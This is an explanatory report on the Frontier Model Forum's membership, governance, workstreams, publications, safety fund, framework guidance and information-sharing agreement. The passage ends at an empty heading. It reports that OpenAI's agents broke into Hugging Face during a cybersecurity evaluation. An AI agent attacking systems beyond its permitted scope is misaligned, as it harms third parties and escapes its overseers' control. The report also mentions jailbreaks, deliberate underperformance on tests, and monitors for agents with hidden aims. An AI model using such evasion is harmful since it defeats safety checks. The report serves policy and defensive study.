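# The Frontier Model Forum: its publications, workstreams and information-sharing agreement

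## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what does it produce?

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organisation through which six large AI developers work together on severe risks from the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Chris Meserole has been its executive director since autumn 2023. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) named the same six members to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

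The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices for AI safety and security and support the development of standards, to advance the science behind them, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on large-scale harm to the public, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and from advanced cyberattacks.

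"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models each year. The Frontier Model Forum uses a firmer definition to decide who may join. According to its *Our mission* page, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer therefore only has to beat the models that were already in wide use a year ago, not today's best model. The Forum chose this looser standard to admit firms that are close behind the leaders.

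### Members, board and budget

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. To meet these criteria, according to a 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research and evaluation. It must also commit to at least three years of financial support.

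These are conditions of entry, and they don't allow the Forum to inspect members or penalise those whose standards slip. Three members may want a body with more power. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the three companies are planning an organisation modelled on FINRA, the industry body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers.

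The member firms control the Forum through its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one employee from each firm. The members from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI work in policy or external affairs. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services. In October 2023, the founders promised to add an outside advisory board with "a range of perspectives and expertise" within months, in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum's current governance summary lists only the director and the operating board.

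Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. In those two years, programmes took 55–61% of spending and administration 35–42%. The budget is very small relative to the size of the member companies and can't pay for a large research staff, so the Forum depends on expertise lent by its members and outside specialists. Under US tax law it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for business associations. Such associations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it.

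### The frontier AI framework

Much of the Forum's work concerns one kind of document. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks: which risks it tests for, what test results require action, and what action it will then take. (The Forum's earlier papers use the term "frontier AI safety framework".)

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the parts of such a framework. The developer identifies the main risks and sets a threshold for each, a level of capability at which a model needs closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. It then runs capability assessments, which are sets of tests that check whether a model has reached the threshold. If the model has, and could enable serious harm as it stands, the developer adds safeguards. The framework also specifies who in the company is responsible for these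 decisions. As a hypothetical example, a developer might set its biological threshold at a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, test each new model against it, and put filters on biological questions before releasing any model that meets it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish such a framework. The Forum's six current members all signed, and all have since published one. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. The six outside the Forum were Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

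### Workstreams: from a meeting to a paper

The Forum organises its expert work into standing programmes, which it calls workstreams. Its annual report lists AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security and Frontier AI Frameworks, and it has since added AI-Nuclear. AI-Cyber covers attacks that people carry out with a model's help, while AI Security covers attacks on the models themselves and on the systems that train and run them. Chemical weapons fall within the Forum's remit but have no workstream of their own.

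Staff of the member firms take part in all five workstreams, along with outside experts from the relevant fields. For biology, the Forum draws on virologists, microbiologists, bioengineers and specialists in pandemic preparedness, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page. AI-Cyber draws on people who work in network security, cryptography, threat detection and incident response. AI Security runs workshops for cybersecurity professionals and AI researchers. For the frameworks workstream, the Forum seeks organisations that have written or applied a framework, as well as researchers and policymakers. These descriptions give disciplines rather than names, so it is hard to judge from outside how much influence the non-members have.

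The biology group has the most regular documented schedule. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, it held "bi-monthly" meetings (either every two months or twice a month) of internal and external biosafety experts on threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. Those discussions contributed to three papers in six months: a classification of biological safety tests in December 2024, a proposal in March 2025 on which test results to publish and which to keep private, and a brief on biosafety thresholds in May 2025. Domain experts review anything on biology before publication for information hazards, meaning the risk that true information will help someone cause harm, so the public papers are a filtered version of what the experts discussed. AI-Cyber and AI-Nuclear apply the same kind of review.

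The Forum's work on nuclear security can be followed from beginning to end. Through the second half of 2025, the Forum consulted experts with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training institute. According to VCDNP, the two organisations held virtual meetings in July and October. They then held a half-day meeting and a panel discussion on 2 December, both under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Two publications followed. VCDNP (2025) presents one, a paper from a workshop series that the Forum funded, as independent research. The other is the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a short research update of 30 January 2026.

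In this case, the outside experts changed the question. They pointed out that work on nuclear weapons themselves would stall without classified information, so the group turned instead to the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities. The central distinction in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also came from conversations with experts. The brief separates two dangers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Agents could let unskilled people use specialist biological software, or let skilled people do greater harm with it.

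### The publications

The Forum mainly publishes issue briefs and technical reports. An issue brief is a short paper that sets out definitions or early practice on one question. A technical report is longer and explains how to carry out one part of a frontier AI framework. In September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, one research update, five public comments and one testimony.

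| Year | Issue briefs | Technical reports | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 | 2 public comments |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | 2 public comments |
| 2026 (to September) | 6 | 1 | 1 research update, 1 public comment, 1 testimony |

The early briefs mostly define terms and describe basic methods. The first, in October 2023, defined red teaming, the practice of testing a model by attacking it as an adversary would. In 2024 the Forum covered how to measure the computing power used to train a model, basic security practices, early best practices for safety evaluations, and AI as a tool for cyber defence. That November it covered the components of a framework, and in December it published two classifications of safety tests, one general and one for biology.

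In 2025, the Forum published almost entirely on frameworks and biology. It began the year with a brief on thresholds, and between April and August it published four technical reports, on capability assessments, risk categories and thresholds, safeguards, and third-party assessments. The year's other three briefs were about biology. The Forum then published no briefs or technical reports for almost six months.

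The Forum's publications covered a wider range of subjects in 2026. A January brief dealt with monitoring the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which can give a developer some warning of what a model is about to do. In February the Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation, in which a company copies the capabilities of a competitor's model by training its own model on the competitor's outputs without permission. It also published a fifth technical report, on cyber risks, that month. It then published briefs on information sharing and incident reporting in May, the security of AI agents in June, and testing in several languages in July, followed by the brief on agents and biological tools. Most of these subjects arise once models are in use and under attack, whereas the frameworks papers had dealt largely with what a developer should decide and test before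 release.

All five public comments went to the US government. Four responded to drafts or requests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the AI institute it houses, and the fifth concerned the government's AI Action Plan.

Since the September list, the Frontier Model Forum has published one significant item, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a method for scoring jailbreaks (techniques that get a model to provide help its safeguards should block). The framework was out by 10 November 2026, when Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compared it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. An assessor scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover.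 This is Version 1.0, and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors give similar ratings, as they must for the scale to be useful. Public comments are open until 21 December 2026. The announcement includes endorsements from executives at five member firms but no statement from Meta.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's research priorities are easiest to see in the work it funds. It funds research mainly through the AI Safety Fund, a pool of about $12 million that dates from late 2023. The four founding companies contributed the money together with philanthropic donors Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The fund is several times larger than the Forum's annual revenue, and its second round of grants alone exceeded the Forum's 2025 revenue.

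In April 2024, the fund announced its first round of grants, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund invited these grantees rather than holding an open competition, and asked them for new ways to evaluate models. The subjects were biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Grantees could study only models that developers had already deployed.

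In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported on two products of the fund's early grants. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with original micrographs and photographs that measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, organised by the steps an attacker would have to take. SecureBio's test went to safety teams, regulators and academics, but the bacterial set could not be released before an information hazard review.

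For its second round, the fund called for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. It received more than 100 and awarded over $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the recipients and their projects. SecureBio won a second grant, to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that pursue hidden aims, the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting proteins designed to mimic dangerous ones, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. At least five of the 11 project titles refer to agents, and the grants came well before the Forum's own run of papers on the subject. None of the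 titles refers to synthetic content, although it was one of the four themes.

The two rounds total about $9.2 million. Meserole told Congress the figure was "more than $10 million", and the published rounds don't account for the difference, though the Forum also funds some research directly. One such project, jointly with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, is a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do expert-level biology. One group attempts a multi-step procedure with a leading AI model, and a control group attempts it with only the internet. The trial addresses the question behind the biological thresholds more directly than a written test can, because it measures what people manage to do in the laboratory. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results and decides whether and when they are published.

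The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, initially ran the fund. In June 2025, with the second round still undecided, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over direct management. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research. The fund is meant to pay for independent evaluation of the developers' models, but the Forum's board consists of those developers' employees.

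## What do its reports tell developers to do?

The Forum's guidance covers the parts of a frontier AI framework, from identifying risks to adding safeguards, and adds a step in which outsiders check the work. When the Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it argued that shared practices would clarify what counts as adequate and let people compare developers' assurances. But the reports mostly describe what member firms already do, and they usually offer options rather than requirements.

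The Forum has covered biological weapons more fully than any other risk. A developer might have just trained a general-purpose model somewhat stronger than its last one and want to know whether the new model is safe to release.

### Identifying risks

The developer first decides which risks its framework should cover. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), frameworks are most useful for risks with four features: the model adds to the danger beyond what a search engine already offers, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible way it could happen, and it could happen very quickly or be impossible to reverse. Biological weapons have all four. Each Forum member's framework covers at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous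 behaviour, such as a system that automates AI research or pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

The developer then does threat modelling, which means working out who might use the model to cause harm and how. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to the help a model might give, or start from the model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them. The Forum recommends doing both, using expert surveys, forecasting studies and tabletop exercises. This produces threat scenarios, each specifying a type of attacker, the tasks they face and the abilities they would need from the model. One scenario for the imagined model might involve a small group with no training in biology that wants to make a known pathogen.

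The Forum doesn't set a minimum death toll or probability for including a risk. It mentions that the UK government classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds, but says developers have no standard definition of their own. An unlikely risk can still be credible, so each firm has to judge where caution turns into speculation.

### Setting thresholds

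Frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first, the "enabling capability threshold", is an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. The second is how much risk can remain, with safeguards in place, for the developer to release the model or train it further. A developer can therefore still release a model that crosses the first threshold if the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

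A developer could base the first threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. It could also use the probability of harm, which matters most but is very hard to estimate. Most firms compromise by using the model's capabilities. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the core threshold is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". A person with the knowledge would still need a laboratory and materials, so the Forum advises firms to treat the threshold mainly as a trigger for more tests or safeguards.

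All six members had a version of this threshold by May 2025, but they differed on who the model helps, how much help counts, and what to compare it with.

| Member | Who the model helps | How much help counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who aren't subject experts | "Material" uplift, enough to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | "Significant" assistance | Online resources from 2023 |
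| Google DeepMind | People with few resources | A "substantial" increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | Several levels, from low-skilled people to experts | "Meaningful" uplift, or much lower barriers | Currently available tools and information |
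| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" assistance with known threats | Tools available in 2021 |

The baseline in the last column can be fixed or moving. A fixed baseline, such as 2023, stops the standard from slipping as AI improves, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it could hold back a careful firm while less careful competitors go ahead. A moving baseline counts only what a new model adds to the tools people already have. This allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but the total becomes large.

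Some frameworks also let a firm relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without equivalent protection. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must first confirm that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's framework at the time had a similar clause, in which the company promised to argue for regulation.

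### Assessing capabilities

The developer runs evaluations to find out whether the imagined model has reached the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* defines these as measurements of capabilities or behaviours that matter for safety. The Forum published a separate taxonomy for biology in December 2024, which sorts evaluations by method and by domain. The methods are benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), red-teaming exercises, and controlled studies of what people can do with and without the model. The domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of laboratory and research processes. A multiple-choice biology exam, for example, is a benchmark of scientific knowledge.

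The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to turn such evaluations into a judgment about risk. The least demanding is a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with an older one on benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning. This takes days. If the new model consistently scores below one that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer can stop testing. The imagined model is stronger than its predecessor, so it probably needs more testing. But the Forum accepts that a modest improvement may not require more testing if the model is far from the threshold, and doesn't say how large "modest" is.

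The next stage is a bottleneck assessment, in which biologists identify the steps that currently stop novices from making a weapon and the developer tests whether the model helps novices get past them. Most of these tests belong to the hazardous knowledge domain, and red-teamers with biological expertise can test for things that fixed questions miss. The developer also tests whether the model can carry out biological research by itself, which belongs to the automation domain. The Forum recommends using a version of the model that rarely refuses, because attackers can often get past refusals. Testers should also check that a low score reflects a lack of ability, and not a refusal or deliberate underperformance. This stage can take from a few days to a couple of weeks.

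If no clear bottleneck remains, the developer can run a threat simulation. One option is a controlled trial like the one the Forum funds with Sentinel Bio, in which novices attempt a safe substitute for a long sequence of steps in an attack. The difference in success rates between novices with and without the model measures uplift directly. A study that provides a laboratory can overstate uplift because it removes an obstacle real attackers face, and a small study can miss a real effect. Simulations are very expensive, so the Forum suggests that firms might run them periodically instead of for every model.

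The Forum mainly recommends that developers not rely on a single test when making a decision from this evidence, but it says nobody yet knows which combination of results shows that a model has crossed the threshold. It describes separating the people who run the tests from those who decide on release, and making the people who decide clearly responsible for the remaining risk, but it leaves each developer to choose how to organise this.

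### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's 322-question Virology Capabilities Test is a good example of evidence for a bottleneck assessment. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the test is meant to help establish whether frontier models could enable malicious people to do dangerous virology work. SecureBio and its collaborators wrote the questions with dozens of virologists with doctorates, and included problems that researchers usually learn to solve through experience.

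The test is hard even for specialists. In results published by SecureBio and its collaborators in April 2025, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts one fairly clear argument for ruling out risk at this stage: if a novice using the model performs well below expert level on the key tasks, the bottleneck remains. A developer could hardly make that argument from o3's score, but the score doesn't show that o3 crossed the threshold, because the test measured the model alone. A novice might not know what to ask or have the manual skill to follow a correct answer. The score is a strong reason to run a trial with real novices.

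SecureBio has moved in the same direction. Its *2025 in Review* describes the aim of assessing whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, beyond whether it knows biology. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since o3, so a new frontier model is very unlikely to score reassuringly low on this test.

### Applying safeguards

If the developer decides that its model has crossed the biological threshold, it can consult two Frontier Model Forum reports from 2025. *Frontier Mitigations* groups the available safeguards into five types, and *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* applies them to biology.

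| Type of safeguard | Example in biology | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting capabilities | Removing detailed work on dangerous pathogens from the training data | Also removes knowledge useful for medicine, and the model may infer what is missing |
| Shaping behaviour | Training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons | Jailbreaks or a little further training can defeat it |
| Detecting misuse | Software that screens questions and answers | Users can split a request into harmless-looking parts, and the filter may block real scientists |
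| Controlling access | Releasing the model to verified researchers first | Monitoring gets harder as access widens |
| Supporting outside defences | Helping to improve the screening of DNA orders | The developer doesn't control these defences |

The Forum mainly recommends that developers use several layers of safeguards that fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but the second and third add nothing against a trick that defeats them all. The Forum also stresses defences outside the model, because other developers may later train equally capable models with no safeguards.

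The Forum doesn't say which combination of techniques is best, but in July 2025 it marked those that all six members named in their frameworks. Among methods that alter the model or monitor its use, only refusal training and automatic monitoring of inputs and outputs appeared in all six frameworks. Some members' frameworks also included filtering training data and watching accounts for suspicious patterns. Other ideas, such as secretly slowing the model down or giving worse answers to a suspected attacker, were still experimental.

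After adding safeguards, the developer tests them separately and together. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the tests don't underestimate the risk. Some also try to estimate the remaining risk from how well the safeguards hold up and from expert opinion on the number and skill of attackers. The developer then decides whether that risk is acceptable, but the Forum gives no figure for an acceptable level.

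### Outside assessors and what to publish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that outside assessors can do. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or checking its methods and reasoning. They can test the developer's conclusions with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also supply expertise that the developer lacks, which helps the developer but is a less independent check.

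For the imagined model, the first two jobs would be the most useful. The Forum suggests that a limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a threshold, while one near or beyond it might also benefit from independent testing. It recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, and allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of the open-ended testing. It gives no rule for what should happen if an assessor disagrees with the developer, which weakens the check in the cases where it would matter most.

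The developer also has to decide what to disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels:

- **Public:** the question the test addressed, its general method, the expertise of any participants, the main findings and the limitations. The name of the model and some example tasks usually belong here too.
- **Trusted experts:** full threat models, detailed methods and a closer interpretation of the results. This group can include governments, selected researchers and other developers.
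- **Private:** weaknesses that someone could exploit, details of training data, and private test sets. The developer might share a weakness more widely once it has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

How much a developer should publish about a model can depend on the results of its assessment. If the model is found to be safe, the developer can publish a fairly full account, and some experts argue that it should, so that others can check the claim. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Security is a valid reason to withhold the rest, but the public then has the least evidence about the models that most need good safeguards.

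Model reports also vary between firms. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Each contained useful details that the other two left out.

### When agents use biological tools

The procedure above is mostly for models that answer people's questions. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum addressed agents that operate biological tools, which are specialised AI models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. It warned that an agent and a tool may together have capabilities that don't show up when a developer tests either alone, so safe results for each don't show that the combination is safe.

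Agents can already do some of this work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for the research organisation RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that the agents could manage initial interactions with such tools. This ability could reduce the expertise a user needs, but it is well short of designing a weapon, and the researchers called for specific tests of agents' design abilities.

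The July brief shows two gaps in the earlier guidance. The core biological threshold covers help to novices, but not the brief's other concern, that skilled people could do greater harm. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found full agreement among its members only on measuring help to low-skilled people, although several also had thresholds for experts. The second gap is in safeguards. Refusal training and misuse detection are common in general-purpose models, but in July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described both as only theoretical for biological tools. If a tool has no safeguards, the agent's developer and whoever controls access to the tool have to provide most of the protection. The brief identifies areas of concern and subjects for research, and calls its conclusions preliminary.

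### How the cyber guidance differs

The February 2026 report on cyber risk follows the same steps and uses two core thresholds. One is help for non-experts, as in biology. The other is a system's ability to carry out a complete cyberattack without human intervention, which could let attackers operate continuously against many targets at once. Members also consider whether a model can find previously unknown software flaws and whether it can break into well-defended systems.

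The Frontier Model Forum also gives more weight to benefits for defenders, because the skills attackers use to find flaws also help defenders find and fix them. A firm might therefore offer its strongest cyber capabilities to vetted defenders while restricting them for everyone else. One problem with the tests is that simulated networks often have no human defenders, so they may be easier to attack than real ones. The report also notes that members' thresholds generally don't cover highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though these may be able to cause the most harm.

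### Could two firms reach opposite decisions?

The reports contain some numbers, such as how long tests take and which year a member uses as its baseline, but none of them defines when a model has crossed a threshold. The closest the reports come to decision rules is saying that a developer can clear a model if it is weaker than one already judged safe or if it leaves a key bottleneck in place. If a model meets neither condition, the Frontier Model Forum says only that the developer "may" add safeguards or test further.

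Two careful firms could therefore follow the guidance and still disagree about the same model. In an invented example, 10% of novices can complete a safe laboratory exercise with the tools of 2021, 25% with today's tools, and 30% with the new model. A firm that uses 2021 as its baseline would find an increase of 20 percentage points and might well call it significant. A firm that uses today's tools would find an increase of five points and might not. The first firm would then add safeguards before release, and the second may not have to. Even if both firms used today's tools as the baseline, they could disagree about whether five points is significant.

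The Forum gives several reasons for leaving developers this freedom. The science of evaluation is young, and a fixed method could soon be out of date. Firms also differ in their resources and in how they release models. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't rely on the same safeguards as one that keeps the model on its own servers. The Forum therefore accepts any method that rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety. It argues that developers shouldn't decide alone how much risk is acceptable, because that question needs public debate.

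These are good reasons not to prescribe particular tests, but much weaker reasons to leave the baseline open, since six firms could agree on a common year, or report results against two baselines, without any scientific advance. Progress on definitions has also been slow. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it might be useful to agree on what "significant" uplift means in biology. Nine months later, it repeated the suggestion for cyber risk, still without defining the term.

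The Forum suggests that developers could narrow the differences over baselines by committing to safeguards at least as strict as those already common in the industry. They would also need to share enough about their own safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to know what that standard is.

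## How does the information-sharing agreement work, and what limits it?

In March 2025, the Forum's members all signed a voluntary agreement to share some information privately about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. It also tried a simpler arrangement, alerting researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published threat reports.

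The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or training data that an attacker has tampered with.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers are and how they get in.
- **Capabilities of concern:** things a model can do that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping with CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

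Members don't have to share what they find, and firms outside the Forum can't take part. The Forum has described the agreement but hasn't published its text. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists only an announcement, a progress update and an issue brief. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agreement sets deadlines, whether a firm can receive information without ever contributing any, or what happens to a firm that misuses what it receives.

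### Following one jailbreak

Suppose a tester at one member firm finds a way to phrase questions that gets the firm's model to help grow a dangerous virus. Competitors' models may have the same weakness. This jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, so the firm may share it, though staff would probably ask the firm's lawyers first. If the lawyers agree, the firm passes the details to the other members in confidence through the Forum.

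A competitor can then use the details for nine purposes, which the Forum lists in a May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The table applies each purpose to the imagined jailbreak.

| Permitted use | What the competitor could do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the people who use the jailbreak |
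| Safe development of models | Generate training examples that teach its model to refuse such questions |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone uses the jailbreak on its model |
| Model evaluations | Add the jailbreak to its safety tests |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters to block the jailbreak |
| Safety research | Study why the jailbreak works |
| Safety guidance | Update its internal safety policies |
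| Monitoring and detection | Set alerts for similar conversations |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own products for the same flaw |

All nine uses must serve safety or security. The competitor therefore couldn't use the jailbreak to make its model better at virology, or to persuade customers that the other firm's model is unsafe. The rule is harder to apply when a safety improvement also has commercial value. A model that resists jailbreaks is easier to sell to a hospital or a bank, so the competitor would have improved its product with another firm's work. The published terms seem to allow this if the purpose is safety, but a firm's purpose is hard to check, and the Forum hasn't described any audits.

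### Sharing, reporting and responding

In the May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and is meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it, and the affected developer usually leads it.

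The firm's warning to its competitors is information sharing. If a user later uses the jailbreak to get help with a real virus, the law may require the firm to report this to a regulator. Blocking the user, fixing the model and working with the authorities would be incident response.

The Forum doesn't want sharing information to trigger a duty to report it, and argues that firms would share less if it did. It also recommends defining reportable incidents precisely, and suggests that near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels.

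The argument about candour is persuasive, because a company's lawyers would be reluctant to approve a warning that might start an investigation. But the Forum's members are among the firms that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping the definitions narrow. If near misses go only to other developers, regulators will learn about a problem after it has caused harm. There are ways to avoid this. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses to NASA in confidence, and the regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations they report promptly.

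### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May, the Forum said that the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

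Neither publication reports how many items members shared, how many firms contributed or what any firm changed as a result. One company might have supplied almost everything. So far, the Forum's own description is the only evidence that the agreement works. The Forum could publish the number of items in each category, and the typical time between discovering a flaw and warning other members, without revealing anything dangerous.

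In February, the Forum also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this expansion in May. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026, noted that the Forum's members didn't include SpaceXAI or any start-ups.

A serious incident in July 2026 would have been an obvious occasion to use the agreement. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI and two independent research firms published detailed technical reports on 26 August, according to Forlini's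 *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

There is no public sign that OpenAI used the Forum's agreement after the break-in. In its technical report, OpenAI describes sharing updates on its blog and in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Exchanges under the agreement are confidential, so OpenAI may also have briefed the other members without the public knowing. But Hugging Face, the company under attack, isn't a member, so it couldn't have been warned through the agreement.

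The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The center is still only a plan. It could reach power companies and hospitals that the Forum's agreement leaves out, but developers might be more guarded if they thought a warning to the department could lead to regulatory action.

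### Copying by Chinese firms

The best-documented use of the Forum to share information concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this with their own models, for example, to make a smaller and cheaper version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) covers adversarial distillation, which often breaches the copied model's terms of use.

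On 6 April 2026, six weeks after the Forum published the brief, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors. It cited people familiar with the matter. The report doesn't establish that the firms were using the March 2025 agreement, but the agreement covers threats such as unauthorised access, and better detection is one of its permitted uses.

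On safety, the Forum argues that a copy of a model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Just Security adds that Chinese developers often publish the weights of these copies, so anyone can download them and cheaply remove any training to refuse dangerous requests.

American firms also have a strong commercial reason to act against copying. The Forum describes distillation in general as a cost-effective way to transfer capabilities, so a company that copies a model can avoid some development costs and charge less. Developers would object even if a Chinese firm added excellent safeguards to its copy, because the firm would still have broken the terms of use and would be a cheaper competitor.

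The safety reason is strongest for copies that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, especially if anyone can download them. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were 4–7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from 6–10 months in 2025. Distillation may explain part of this change, but Chinese developers also do their own research. For copies that are mainly better at writing or ordinary office work, the commercial reason probably matters much more.

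In his June 2026 testimony to Congress, which Just Security quotes, Meserole said antitrust law had made members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". So the members may be able to compare signs that someone is copying their models, but they haven't agreed on how to respond.

### Why competitors worry about antitrust law

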